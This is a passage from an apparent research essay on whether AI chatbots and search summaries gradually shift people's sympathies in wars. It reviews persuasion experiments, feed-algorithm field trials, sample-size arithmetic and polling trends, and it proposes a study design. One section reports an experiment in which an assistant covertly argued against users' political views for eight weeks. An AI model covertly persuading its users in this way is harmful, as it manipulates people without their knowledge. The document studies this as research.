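Together, the four effects fell by roughly half in a week. Individually, they ranged from disappearing completely to apparently growing, so they don't give a reliable value for r. Only 38% of the people who read articles and 54% of those who watched videos came back for the second survey, although dropout didn't appear to depend on what they had seen.

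Baum and colleagues conclude that a short article or clip can affect opinions for a week or more. They learned much less about whether the effects of repeated exposure add up. In the marijuana experiment, 1,194 people read assigned articles in both weeks, but they were split among nine combinations of articles, with at most 148 readers each. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of two Fox articles ran from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, so the second article could have reversed the effect of the first or multiplied it several times over.

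### Why testing a second dose takes so many people

For an effect of d standard deviations, the sample-size formula introduced with the AI summaries shortens to:

n per group = 15.7 ÷ d²

Detecting an effect of 0.12 SD requires about 1,090 people per group. Detecting an effect a quarter of that size, 0.03 SD, requires 16 times as many, or about 17,400.

To find out whether a second dose adds anything, researchers compare people who received two doses with people who received one. The difference between the groups is only the second dose's added effect. If one dose moves people by 0.12 SD and a second adds half as much, researchers need about 4,360 people per group to detect the extra 0.06 SD. If the first dose moves people by only 0.03 SD and the second again adds half as much, they need almost 70,000 per group.

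Testing whether the second dose is weaker than the first is even harder, because researchers must subtract one estimated effect from the other, and the difference carries the random error of both. Andrew Gelman explains in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) that such a difference has twice the standard error of a simple effect in the same sample. Estimating it as precisely as the simple effect therefore takes four times as many people. If the difference is also half the size of the simple effect, detecting it takes four times as many again, or 16 times in all.

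Baum and colleagues calculated how many people they would have needed to distinguish the effect of two Fox articles from that of one. Even if the second article had as much effect as the first, which they consider unlikely, the experiment would have required 33,083 people with all nine combinations of articles, 18,379 with five, or 11,028 with three. They call accumulation "effectively unknowable" through experiments of this kind without strong assumptions.

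That conclusion may be too pessimistic for AI. The short formula gives only about 810 people per group to detect an extra effect of 0.139 SD, the size of the original Fox effect. One possible reason for the difference is that only a quarter of the people in the marijuana experiment read assigned articles in both weeks, so a design that assigned every article would waste fewer participants. Chatbots that argue openly also have larger effects than a news article. If one conversation moves people by 0.36 SD, as in the eight-week study, and a second adds half as much, 485 people per group would be enough to detect the added effect. Ordinary answers to questions about a war probably have much smaller effects, and for those the pessimistic conclusion seems justified.

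Researchers can also measure the cumulative effect by giving one group AI-written news every week for six months, leaving another with its usual sources, and comparing them at the end. If each week's news shifted opinion by 0.02 SD and 90% of the accumulated shift carried over from one week to the next, the groups would differ by 0.19 SD at the end, and about 450 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. If only 50% carried over, the difference would be 0.04 SD, and detecting it would require about 9,800 per group. This experiment would not show how much each week contributed to the total.

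### What could stop effects from adding up

Participants may have heard the arguments before the experiment starts, which political scientists call pretreatment. An American who has followed the war in Gaza for three years has already heard most of the arguments for each side, and they have probably had whatever effect they can have on that person's sympathies.

*Media Measurement Matters*, by Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, provides some evidence for pretreatment, in which earlier exposure to similar messages weakens the effect of new ones. The study, run in February 2018, combined an experiment on partisan articles with records of participants' web browsing. Articles from both Fox and MSNBC could persuade people who generally preferred entertainment to news. People with more polarised media diets changed their attitudes little, and mostly in response to a source they already leaned towards.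 Pretreatment would explain this, but so would stronger convictions and more practice at rejecting opposing arguments. Either way, the people a chatbot could influence most are probably among the least likely to ask it about a war.

Repeating an argument may add little to hearing it once. Baum and colleagues describe two older studies of repeated news exposure. Levendusky found that several doses of like-minded partisan news polarised people more than one dose did, although the second had less effect than the first. Lecheler and de Vreese found that repeated exposure might have no more effect than a single exposure. Epstein's research on the "multiple exposure effect" is closer to Levendusky's finding, as three biased searches in a row shifted votes more than one did, with a smaller gain each time. Those searches took place in one sitting, so the research did not measure what happens over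 weeks.

In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), people became less likely to change their stance as a chatbot conversation went on, and few did so after the twentieth turn. Those who were easily persuaded may have changed their stance early, or people may have grown tired of the discussion. Either way, researchers shouldn't assume that 30 answers have 30 times the effect of one.

Competing messages can also weaken an effect between exposures. Nyhan, Porter and Wood found that both time and sceptical opinion pieces weakened the effects of science coverage on beliefs about climate change. In the model, an opposing message lowers r, the share of the effect retained each week, if it makes people forget or reject what they read earlier. It lowers b, the weekly push, if it arrives in the same week and cancels part of that push. With 90% retained, cutting the weekly push from 0.02 to 0.005 SD reduces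 the long-run effect from 0.20 to 0.05 SD.

### What could make them build

Unlike most topics used in experiments, a war keeps producing new events. An argument for legalising marijuana changes little over a few months, but a chatbot that gives one government's explanation first can do so for a new airstrike, hostage release or failed ceasefire every week. Each answer then contains facts the reader hasn't seen, so it is less likely to be redundant.

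The comparison between chatbots and debaters offers some indirect support for this, because new material seems to matter there, at least within one conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the chatbots' advantage came largely from the amount of information they could provide. Their replies averaged 294 words, against 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited a chatbot to messages of human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it did no better than coached debaters.

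No experiment described here tested whether weekly exposure has a different effect when the material is new each time. Researchers could test this by giving one group the same slanted summary of a war every week and another group a new summary each week with the same slant. If the second group's sympathies kept moving after the first group's had stopped, studies that repeat the same arguments would underestimate the effect of following a war through AI.

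An answer could also change where people get information next. A reader who starts to sympathise with one side may seek out chatbots, channels or friends that agree, which would push the reader further in the same direction. Communication researchers call this a reinforcing spiral. It would make b grow over time, and an experiment that controlled everything people read would miss it.

The evidence for such a spiral is thin. In the marijuana experiment, the article people read in the first week didn't significantly affect which source they chose in the second, and only about a third chose the same outlet both times. One article may be too little to change a habit. *Tailored to you* (2026) reports that habits can shift after several days of AI use. In that study, 992 people sought advice from a chatbot every day for five days, and those with a personalised version differed from the rest in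 how they sought advice and shared information. The chatbot gave personal advice, though, not news.

Slant can also drive people away. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, users whose assistant covertly argued against their views found it more biased after eight weeks than users of the unmodified version did. They were also 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it, though their use hadn't yet fallen detectably. If the people most likely to object to a chatbot's slant stop using it, the remaining users will be those who already agree with it, and its effect on the population may be smaller than early results suggest.

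### AI experiments that lasted for weeks

Few researchers have exposed people to AI repeatedly and measured their opinions along the way. In *Talk2AI*, Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues (2026) published records of 770 Italians who each talked to one chatbot about one topic, once a week for four weeks. The topics were climate change, health misinformation and anxiety about mathematics. After every conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their opinion.

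The design can't show whether the effects added up. Every participant talked to an AI, so there was no comparison group. The study also relied on people's own reports of having changed their minds, which are a poor substitute for asking their opinion before and after. It also shows how hard it is to keep people involved, since only 814 of the 2,644 who registered completed all four conversations.

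*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) has a more useful design. It randomly varied how strongly a chatbot tried to form a relationship with the user, then tracked people's responses over 20 daily sessions, so it could estimate both the effect of stronger relationship-seeking and the change from one session to the next. The responses concerned the AI itself, but researchers could use the same method to vary the slant of a chatbot's answers about a war and ask about users' sympathies after each session.

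The eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues comes closest to testing whether effects on political opinion accumulate. Seven weekly surveys found no clear effect and no sign of growth, with estimates between −0.020 and 0.023 SD. More exposure didn't produce a larger effect either. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict who would give the assistant the most openings to mention a universal basic income. The top third averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the bottom third 0.78, but their opinions moved by similar amounts.

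These results are evidence against rapid accumulation, but the exposure was light. Even the top third had fewer than two persuasive conversations in eight weeks, and the passages naming the policy had a median length of 54 words. The weekly surveys were also too imprecise to detect slow growth. Each estimate had a standard error of almost 0.02 SD, while a steady rise to the final effect of 0.034 SD would have added only about 0.004 SD a week.

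The effect may have faded quickly. It was 0.099 SD among people whose conversations had offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 SD among those with an opening in the previous seven days. Velez and colleagues warn against treating this difference as causal, because people who talk about money or work just before a survey may differ from those who don't.

The long-run effect implied by this result depends on r, the share of the effect that survives each week. Assuming steady exposure, 0.034 SD would already be the limit if half the effect survived each week. With 90% retained, the effect would eventually reach 0.06 SD, and with 97% retained, 0.16 SD. Velez and colleagues had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment, which could have helped narrow this range, but they cancelled it because the first effect was so small.

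## Field experiments that change people's media for weeks

In a field experiment, researchers change one part of what people read or watch in daily life. Participants still decide when to follow the news, and they still hear about a war from friends and other outlets. One such experiment changed participants' social media feeds and measured their views of a foreign war after seven weeks. It did not test an AI intermediary, but it gives a rough idea of how much a change of news source can shift opinion about a war.

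### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X users could choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first. The default algorithmic feed reordered those posts and added others from accounts they didn't follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that used this choice and was run without X's cooperation.

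The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, and 6,043 of them completed a first survey. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and offered $2.50 for staying on it and returning for a final survey. The final survey came seven weeks later on average, and 4,965 people answered it.

The study contained two experiments because participants started on different feeds. It tested the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had been using the chronological feed, and of switching it off for the 3,759 (about three quarters) who had been using the algorithmic feed.

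| Starting feed | Anti-Zelensky sentiment among those who stayed | Anti-Zelensky sentiment among those who switched | Effect of switching on pro-Kremlin attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 33.4% | 40.9% | +0.12 SD |
| Algorithmic | 41.0% | 40.2% | +0.01 SD (could be chance) |

Switching the algorithm on made people 7.4 points less likely to hold a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. It also raised a combined score of pro-Kremlin attitudes towards the war by 0.12 SD (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). An effect of 0.12 SD is close to the smallest a group of 1,206 could reliably detect, so a repeat of the experiment might well find a smaller one.

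These outcomes are closer to sympathy than the question about American aid in Walter's experiment, though someone can dislike Zelensky and still feel for Ukrainians. People who switched the algorithm on also gave more priority to domestic issues such as immigration and crime, and more of them objected to the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Their party loyalty and feelings about the two parties didn't change. The shifts seem to have come from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this properly.

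A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. News outlets supplied 27% of the posts on the chronological feed and 11% on the algorithmic one. The share from political activists was 22% on the chronological feed and 27% on the algorithmic one. People who switched the algorithm on also began to follow more conservative activists. If they had gone back to the chronological feed, 60% more of its posts would have come from conservative accounts than if they had never left it. This could explain why switching the algorithm off had no effect, since people who had used it for years kept following the accounts they had found through it.

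### Why the Facebook experiments found no change

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from algorithmic to chronological feeds. Gauthier and colleagues recount that the switch changed how much political content these users saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Related studies on Meta's platforms, including those on reshared posts and like-minded sources, also found no effect on attitudes.

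The Meta researchers only switched the algorithm off. Switching off the algorithm on X also had no effect, so the two studies may agree. The Meta researchers might have seen opinions change if they had been able to find people who had never used the algorithm and switch it on for them.

Experiments in which people leave Facebook completely offer some support for this. Leaving removes both the algorithm and the accounts they follow, and in a 2018 experiment this reduced political polarisation. A similar experiment during the 2020 election lowered support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

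The platforms also differ, since X in 2023 was more political than Facebook and its algorithm promoted conservative posts. An algorithm that amplified both sides equally might leave average opinion unchanged. The choice of questions could matter as well. Polarisation and party loyalty didn't move on X in either direction, so a study that measured only those would have reported no effect.

Switching the algorithm on may also have had a different effect from switching it off because different kinds of people had chosen each feed. Those who chose the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated, and more of them used X for hard news. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences and got the same results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control. People were randomly assigned to switch or stay within each starting group, so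 the estimated effect of switching the algorithm on is reliable for the people who experienced it. The comparison between switching on and switching off is weaker, because people had chosen their own starting groups.

### Taking AI away and introducing it

In the model of steady exposure, starting and stopping have equal and opposite effects over the same period. If the long-run effect is 0.20 SD and 90% is retained each week, a new user of AI summaries would move by 0.11 SD in eight weeks, and a long-term user who stopped would move back by the same amount in that time.

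X didn't follow this pattern. Anti-Zelensky sentiment among people who had just switched the algorithm on (40.9%) was almost the same as among its long-term users (41.0%). People who switched the algorithm off lost almost none of the effect. If seven weeks were enough to reach the full effect, it must fade quickly, and they should have lost nearly all of it by the end. Either something kept renewing the effect, as the accounts they followed would, or the new and long-term users differed from the start and their similar percentages were a coincidence.

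A trial that takes a chatbot away from regular users could therefore find no change even if the chatbot had changed their sympathies when they adopted it. They might keep reading a news site they found through its links, or keep judging a war by standards they picked up from it. These habits probably have a weaker influence than a followed account, which supplies new posts every day without effort from the user. The difference between the effects of starting and stopping may therefore be smaller for AI, but nobody seems to have tested this.

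The closest AI experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), tested the effects of giving up AI. Researchers recruited 2,895 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and would accept $40 a week to stop using AI. A browser extension blocked AI sites for those assigned to stop, and the researchers recorded when anyone broke the agreement. They invited participants to a follow-up survey two weeks after the main study ended. The study measured well-being and social life, but the same method would work for opinions about a war. A null result would be hard to interpret, for the reason X's users illustrate.

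Researchers can avoid the problem by studying people who are new to the tool. This is still possible for chatbots, since Haner found that 65% of Americans never get news from them. Researchers could give half of a group of non-users a free subscription and pay them weekly to ask about the news. AI summaries are harder to study this way because most people who use a search engine have already seen them. But nobody has read an AI summary about a new war on the day it begins, so researchers who already have a panel in place could hide the summaries from half the panel and let the other half see them from the start.

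### A month of CNN for Fox News viewers

In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran an experiment that changed what people watched on television. They published it in 2025 as *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), they recruited about 800 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News, nearly all of them Republicans. They paid more than 300 of these viewers $15 an hour to watch CNN and quizzed them on what they had seen. Those paid to watch averaged almost six hours of CNN a week.

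Beliefs about current events changed most. The CNN viewers were 13 points less likely to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Joe Biden won, and 10 points less likely to believe that Biden's supporters were happy when police got shot. Yale Alumni Magazine reports a 7-point rise in support for voting by mail. The CNN viewers liked Trump less, but their party loyalty and attitudes to race, policing and climate change stayed the same.

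Most of the Fox viewers who were paid to watch CNN went back to Fox when the payments stopped. Kalla called the later data inconclusive but said that many of the effects appeared to have gone. Watching CNN seems to have formed few lasting habits, whereas people in the experiment on X kept following the accounts they had found.

The comparison also understates the change for participants who replaced Fox with CNN. Truth or Fiction quotes the researchers as saying they didn't explicitly tell participants to stop watching Fox, so some may have just added CNN. Even so, six hours a week is far more exposure than a few AI summaries that each take seconds to read.

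Broockman and Kalla attribute much of the effect to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out the others. During the experiment, CNN concentrated on Covid and election integrity, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. In an example Kalla gave from foreign affairs, Fox covered the Abraham Accords, the 2020 agreements between Israel and several Arab states, about 15 times as much as CNN did. Someone who watched only CNN might have barely heard of them.

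A chatbot has less opportunity to filter in this way, because the user chooses the question. But people can't ask about an event they have never heard of, so much of what they ask still depends on their television or newspaper. The chatbot also chooses which facts to include in each answer, and has more freedom when the question is broad, such as "What's happening in the war?" A trial should therefore show participants a list of recent events and ask which ones they have heard of. If people with AI summaries recognise fewer of the events that harm one side, filtering is a likely cause of any change in their sympathies.

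### AI trials that lasted for days or weeks

Researchers no longer need a platform's permission to change what its users see. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's X feeds as they browsed, moving hostile political posts up or down. Beckwith reports in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X’s feed can alter political attitudes* that 1,256 people took part for ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Those who saw less hostility felt more than two points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. Nobody knows whether the effects lasted. Warmth towards a political party is similar to sympathy for a side in a war, and the method works on any web page, including search results.

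Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to study AI summaries. For two weeks in early 2026, it hid Google's AI Overviews from a random group of American users and moved the other results up to fill the gap. A control group saw Google as usual, and a third group had to use Google's conversational AI Mode. Altogether, 1,065 people took part. In the first two groups, over 95% said afterwards that they had noticed no change or weren't sure.

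Google produced a summary for about 42% of searches. When the extension hid it, average clicks through to ordinary websites rose from 0.38 to 0.61 per search. The number of searches didn't change, and people were just as satisfied with the results. In the third group, many people removed the extension or installed another one to get around it, so Agarwal and Sen treat those results as exploratory.

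They studied web traffic and satisfaction with search, not political opinions, but their results give some indication of what people would read without an AI summary. Even with the summary hidden, 54% of these searches ended without a click on an outside site, compared with 72% when it was visible. So for many people, the alternative to an AI summary is a glance at the headlines and short extracts on the results page. If the same holds for searches about wars, experiments that compare a summary with a full article overestimate how much most people would otherwise have read.

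*News Customization with AI* (Chopra, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) measured political attitudes in an experiment with TailorMadeTimes, a news app the researchers built to rewrite Associated Press articles with AI while keeping the events and core facts the same. Americans used the app for about four minutes a day over ten days in October 2024. Some could choose a more liberal, conservative, positive or simple version of each article, while a control group received one fixed version without knowing which.

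Being able to choose made people more satisfied with their news, but it had no effect on polarisation or factual knowledge. When political versions were available, Democrats spent 24% of their time on the liberal one and Republicans 25% on the conservative one, so the two groups' reading differed less than it could have. The result is therefore weak evidence about the effects of reading slanted articles constantly. It also fits Broockman and Kalla's argument, since the app changed how articles presented events but not which events they covered.

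In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher assigned Californian voters to learn about ballot measures from either a chatbot or a realistic alternative, a digital voter guide, in the weeks around the November 2024 election. The chatbot drew on official voter guide information, and the voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than those who used the digital guide. A war has no official guide that both sides accept, but researchers could give one group a chatbot restricted to a set of news articles and the other group the articles themselves.

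The longest completed trial of political influence is still the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. They built their own assistant instead of altering an existing one, which gave them complete control over its instructions but made recruitment difficult. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. Only 0.7% of conversations were about the war in Iran.

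Longer trials have been proposed. Oh's proposal, *Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?*, would follow 600 to 900 people for six months. One group would have no access to a designated chatbot, another would use it freely, and a third would use a version instructed to present several perspectives. Surveys at the start, after three months and after six months would measure polarisation and opinions on eight to ten policy areas. The American Economic Association's trial registry also lists a plan, revised in March 2025, to give 12,000 people in 20 groups different AI tools and news reports.

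No completed trial appears to have randomised ordinary AI use or AI summaries for weeks and then measured sympathies in a war.

### A design for AI summaries of a war

Agarwal and Sen's method could fill much of this gap if researchers ran it for longer and added questions about a war. They should recruit people who say they search for news of the war at least once a week, and check this against their browsing history with their consent. In Agarwal and Sen's study, participants in the two main groups made about 45 Google searches a week each. If 0.7% of searches were about a particular war, the share that Velez and colleagues found for conversations about Iran, and 42% of those produced a summary, the average person would see three or four summaries about it in six months. The effect of so few summaries would be almost impossible to detect.

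The results would then apply only to people who follow the war. To estimate the effect on the whole population, researchers would need a separate survey of how many people follow it. They should also recruit speakers of different languages and people with ties to each side.

After a first survey, the extension would assign each person to one of three groups.

| Group | What the extension does in searches about the war | Purpose |
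|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaves the page alone | Ordinary use |
| 2 | Removes the AI summary and closes the gap | The comparison without AI summaries |
| 3 | Adds a labelled AI summary when Google shows none | The effect of seeing more summaries |

The main result is the difference between groups 1 and 2. In a war that has already lasted for years, it would measure the effect of taking summaries away, so a null result would have the weakness described above. In a new war, it would measure the effect of introducing them. If there is no new war to study, group 3 is a partial substitute, because Google leaves summaries off some news searches. But the researchers would have to produce the extra summaries themselves, and these might differ from Google's.

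Limiting the changes to searches about the war would make the experiment harder to notice. The extension would need to recognise these searches in every language the participants use. It should also save each summary it shows or hides, so that researchers can score its slant as they would in a weekly audit.

An experiment could reasonably run for six months, with surveys after one, three and six months and a final one six months after it ends. The surveys would cover sympathies, facts, policy and recent events. They should also ask which outlets participants follow, because lasting changes in habits seem to have sustained the effect seen on X.

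The final survey should look unrelated to the extension, just as Walter's follow-up looked unrelated to his chatbot. A polling company could send it under another name and mix the questions about the war with others on health, taxes and sport. Few of Agarwal and Sen's participants noticed the missing summaries, but their surveys didn't repeatedly ask about a war. If a study did, some participants would guess its purpose and might adjust their answers.

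Phones are the biggest practical problem. The extension in the Google experiment worked only in Chrome on a desktop computer, and researchers can't hide summaries that someone reads on a phone. They could pay for a separate app or ask people to do their searches about the war on a computer, but neither would hide every summary. Google could also break the extension at any time by changing the layout of its results.

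### How non-compliance increases the sample

Some people assigned to go without AI summaries will see them anyway, and some people in the other group won't see any. This brings the two groups closer together. If c is the difference between the groups in the share of people who actually receive the treatment, the intention-to-treat effect is c times the effect on those whose exposure changed. The sample-size formula then becomes:

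n per group = 15.7 ÷ (c × d)²

Here d is the effect on the people whose exposure changed. Halving c multiplies the required sample by four, because c is squared.

In Velez and colleagues' experiment, for example, assignment to the persuading assistant raised the share of people who had at least one conversation that included the assigned argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average shift of 0.034 SD by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 SD for the people who had such a conversation because of their assignment. Detecting that effect took almost four times as many people as it would have if everyone had complied.

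The next table applies the formula to an effect of 0.12 SD among people whose exposure changed.

| Difference in exposure between the groups (c) | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1,090 |
| 85% | 1,510 |
| 70% | 2,230 |
| 50% | 4,360 |

Oh's proposal falls well short of these numbers. It would split 600 to 900 people into three groups of 200 to 300. Even with perfect compliance and no dropouts, the smallest effect it could reliably detect would be 0.23 to 0.28 SD. Its chance of detecting an effect of 0.12 SD would be between 22% and 31%.

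Also asking about opinions beforehand, again with a correlation of 0.8 between the answers, would cut the number of people needed at full compliance from 1,090 to about 390 per group. With 900 people, Oh could just detect an effect of 0.12 SD by combining the two chatbot groups and comparing them with the third. But this would assume that the ordinary and balanced chatbots have the same effect, which the trial is meant to test.

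Perfect compliance is also unlikely. Oh acknowledges that some people in the chatbot groups won't use the tool consistently and that people in the control group may use other AI tools. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the control group used a chatbot regularly, c would be 50%, and researchers would need about 1,570 people per group even with the earlier survey. A null result from the proposed trial would rule out large effects on political opinion, but not one the size of X's.

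Phones would cause the same problem in the design for AI summaries. If each person did half of their searches about the war on a phone, the extension would remove only half of their exposure, and c would again be 50%, assuming that the effect is proportional to exposure. In both the X experiment and the eight-week chatbot study, about a fifth of participants dropped out. With the same dropout rate, researchers would have to recruit roughly 1,960 people per group to detect an effect of 0.12 SD, and 11,300 to detect 0.05 SD.

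A well-funded team could reach the first number. Paying 1,960 people $40 a week to give up chatbots for six months would cost about $2 million. Hiding AI summaries should cost much less, since people in the Google experiment were just as satisfied without them. Reaching the second number would probably require a large polling company or help from a search engine company. Google could randomise whether millions of users see summaries, on phones as well as computers, but outside researchers would then depend on the company whose product they were testing.

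### Consent, privacy and people outside the trial

Hiding a summary is easier to justify than slanting one. Participants without AI summaries would still see an ordinary page of search results, just as participants in the X experiment used a feed that was available to any user. Velez and colleagues went further and had an assistant covertly argue against participants' views. They told participants at the start that they might encounter persuasive information, and the ethics offices at Yale and Columbia exempted the study from full review. But a basic income is a less sensitive subject than a war in which a participant's relatives may be fighting. Researchers shouldn't invent casualty figures or favour one side for months just to get a larger effect.

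In the war study, researchers could tell participants at the start that the extension records searches and may change some results, then explain the details at the end. This would withhold the hypothesis without misleading anyone about the risks.

The search records could endanger participants. An Iranian or Russian exile's searches might reveal political views or the location of family members. Oh proposes to record the topics of chatbot conversations but not their text, which would protect people better but wouldn't show how strongly the answers favored one side. As a compromise, the extension could identify searches about the war on the person's own computer, remove names and places from the questions, and upload only the AI summaries. Participants should be able to delete any summary before the extension uploads it.

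No trial of this kind can measure every effect of AI summaries on public opinion, because spillover reaches both the treatment and control groups. Broockman and Kalla similarly acknowledged that their experiment was poorly suited to measuring wider effects, such as changes in what other media cover.

Researchers could try to measure one kind of spillover by asking each participant to name a close friend and including the friends in the disguised survey. If friends of people who saw AI summaries became more sympathetic to one side than friends of people who didn't, conversation would be the likely cause. But if the participants moved by 0.12 SD and their friends by 0.012 SD, detecting the friends' shift would take about 109,000 friends per group. Effects that spread through a whole society are easier to look for by comparing towns, regions or countries that received a technology at different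 times.

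## Panel surveys, usage records and polling trends

Long before chatbots existed, researchers compared what news outlets reported about foreign countries with what the public thought of those countries. These comparisons let them study whole nations in ordinary conditions, but they couldn't tell whether coverage had changed opinion or something else had changed both. Anyone who looks for an effect of AI intermediaries in survey data has the same problem.

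### Coverage of foreign countries and opinion of them

In 2004, Wanta, Golan and Lee compared American news coverage of individual countries with survey respondents' ratings of those countries on a "feeling thermometer". The more negative coverage a country received, the more negatively respondents viewed it, while positive and neutral coverage had no relationship with their views (Wanta, 2008, *Applying agenda-setting research in an international context*).

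Zhang and Meadows (2012), in *International Coverage, Foreign Policy, and National Image*, made a similar comparison for 15 countries. They coded 1,382 *New York Times* stories from the first half of 2010 and matched them with a June survey in which 2,717 Americans rated the countries from 0 to 100. The share of negative stories about a country correlated with its rating at −0.53.

That figure depends heavily on Iran, which had both the most negative coverage and the lowest rating. Among the other 14 countries in Zhang and Meadows's data, the correlation is −0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

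The newspaper may not have been the main influence, either. The share of negative mentions in the president's public papers correlated at −0.59 with the ratings and 0.64 with negative coverage. Holding the president's tone constant shrinks the correlation between coverage and ratings to about −0.25. Fifteen countries are too few to separate the two influences, but this is the pattern one would expect if the newspaper and the public were both following the White House, or if all three were reacting to what Iran did.

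Comparisons between countries also don't show who read the coverage. *Can Attention to International News Predict Feelings Toward Foreign Countries?* (2007) used a 1998 survey to test whether people who paid more attention to international news felt differently about 12 countries. It found hardly any relationship after controlling for other factors.

### News and taking sides over Ukraine

Ninković Slavnić, Ilić and colleagues (2025), in *Serbian audiences' news consumption and choosing sides in the Russia-Ukraine war*, surveyed 2,027 Serbians in autumn 2022 and found that 56% sided with Russia and 15% with Ukraine. People who trusted any of four pro-Russian outlets had 2.48 times the odds of siding with Russia compared with people who distrusted those outlets. For example, if half of those who distrusted the outlets sided with Russia, about 71% of those who trusted them would have done so.

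Supporting the ruling party had an even stronger association, with odds 3.28 times as high. Everyone answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the outlets persuaded people or attracted those who already agreed. Ninković Slavnić and colleagues think both probably happened.

For *The enemy behind the scenes*, Wang and Hsu (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in China in March 2022, three weeks into Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and 500 of them again in November. State media blamed the war on the United States, so Wang and Hsu tested whether people who read more of it came to blame America and then to support Russia.

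The study found that each extra point on a five-point scale of state media use predicted 0.101 points more blame of America eight months later, on a scale from 0 to 4. Each extra point of blame in March predicted 0.154 points more support for Russia in November, on a scale from 0 to 8.

Multiplying the two steps gives a tiny effect of 0.016 points, or about 0.01 SD, though Wang and Hsu call the finding strong evidence that propaganda worked. The remaining association between state media and later support for Russia was −0.066 points, which could be due to chance but outweighs the effect that ran through blame. The data therefore don't show that heavier readers of state media became more pro-Russian overall. Average support barely changed between the surveys, from 5.81 to 5.77.

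The campaign may have had most of its effect before March, since 81% of respondents already supported Russia in the first survey. A panel that starts after opinions have settled will miss the earlier influences that shaped them.

### Following political leaders

The Serbian result for the ruling party fits a rival account of how people form opinions about wars. John Zaller argued that most people know little about foreign policy and adopt the positions of politicians they trust. In this account, news outlets matter mainly because they carry those politicians' messages.

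Adam Berinsky applied the idea to American opinion during the Second World War and the Iraq War in *Assuming the costs of war* (2007). He found little evidence that citizens weigh a war's costs against its benefits. The public divided over a war when political leaders did, and gave them great latitude to fight it when they agreed.

If Zaller and Berinsky are right, a chatbot could affect people's sympathies by changing which politicians' messages they hear. But a chatbot that only repeats what a user's party leaders say would have almost no cumulative effect, because the user would have heard the same message from another source. Researchers who ignored party leaders could easily attribute to the chatbot a change that the leaders caused.

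Cues from party leaders do not fully explain the most recent shift in American sympathies over Israel and the Palestinians, which came mainly from independents, who have no party leader to follow. Gallup found that independents favoured the Israelis by 42% to 34% one year and the Palestinians by 41% to 30% the next.

### What a long poll series can show

Gallup's question on the Middle East is one of the longest-running measures of sympathy in a foreign conflict. From 2001 to 2018, the Israelis' lead over the Palestinians averaged 43 points. It began to narrow in 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The table combines Gallup's latest report with earlier figures from AP's *A new Gallup poll shows how Americans' sympathies have shifted* and Gallup's *Less Than Half in U.S. Now Sympathetic Toward Israelis*.

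| February | More with Israelis | More with Palestinians | Israelis' lead | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 54% | 31% | 23 points | Before the Hamas attack of 7 October |
| 2024 | 51% | 27% | 24 points | War in Gaza |
| 2025 | 46% | 33% | 13 points | Temporary ceasefire |
| 2026 | 36% | 41% | −5 points | Ceasefire in force since October 2025 |

One national series can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes, even though the use of AI for news grew as the Israelis' lead shrank. The lead had already fallen by about 20 points from its earlier average before chatbots had much of an audience. Since then, tens of thousands of Palestinians have died, Hamas has released hostages, Israel has fought Iran and the US presidency has changed parties. Older Americans have died and younger ones have reached voting age. Social media and video networks have also overtaken television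 and news organisations' own sites as the most widely used way to get news, according to the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* (2026).

Breaking the figures down by age doesn't solve the problem. Young adults use chatbots for news the most, and those aged 18 to 34 favoured the Palestinians by 53% to 23% in 2026. AI could produce this pattern, but so could differences in the social media young adults use, the friends they have and the wars they remember. Among people aged 35 to 54, a 12-point lead for the Israelis became an 18-point lead for the Palestinians in one year. The figures on chatbot use don't explain such a large shift, though chance may have exaggerated it because each age group in a poll of 1,001 people is small.

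Question wording and order can also affect a trend. Jewish Virtual Library's *Gallup Polls on American Sympathy Toward Israel and the Arabs/Palestinians* notes that earlier questions in a survey are known to influence answers to the sympathy question. Keeping a similar order each year protects Gallup's trend from this effect, but differences in order can still distort comparisons with other pollsters.

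Arithmetic rules out the claim that chatbots alone caused the 18-point change in the lead between 2025 and 2026 by persuading their own users. Each person who switches sides changes the lead by two people, so about 9% of adults would have had to switch. Since 15% of Americans get news from chatbots, about 60% of those users would have had to change sides in a year.

### From users to the national average

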